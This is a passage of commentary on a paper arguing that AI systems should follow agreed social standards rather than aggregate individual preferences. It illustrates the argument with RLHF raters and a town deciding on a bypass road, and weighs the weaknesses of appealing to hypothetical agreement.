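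On this view, raters' choices in RLHF are evidence about a standard, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than say what they personally want. This makes it more reasonable to combine their choices, since two raters who disagree about whether an answer is true can't both be right. But combining them doesn't help when raters understand the standard differently, or when most of them overlook the same thing.

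A standard could be better for Carl than an average. The town might agree that nobody may build a main road within 50 metres of a bedroom without the occupant's consent. An AI could follow this rule without knowing how much Carl values sleep or comparing his loss with Ann's gain.

People may not agree on the standards, but the paper argues that they don't always need to. When a system hardly affects anyone but its owners, they can use it as they like. In other cases, an AI could follow the standards that people would agree to if they negotiated. Agreeing on a few rules should also be easier than agreeing on a scale for comparing everybody's preferences, and people have a strong reason to agree at least on rules that prevent disasters.

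This is persuasive about ordinary disputes, since towns do agree on planning rules without measuring anyone's utility. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker. To work out what Ann, Ben and Carl would agree to, an AI has to predict how they would behave in a negotiation that never happens. The designers have to decide what the three know, what happens if they fail to agree, and who else takes part. If Carl loses his home if talks fail, he will accept almost any offer. The paper notes that an agreement has to be fair to carry moral weight, but it doesn't settle what makes one fair.

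Standards also leave many choices open. If two routes for the bypass both satisfy the 50-metre rule, the town still has to choose between them, perhaps by a vote. The approach works best when there are many AI systems, each with limited powers, and people can revise the rules after a mistake. It offers less protection if somebody builds one much more powerful AI that doesn't need to negotiate.
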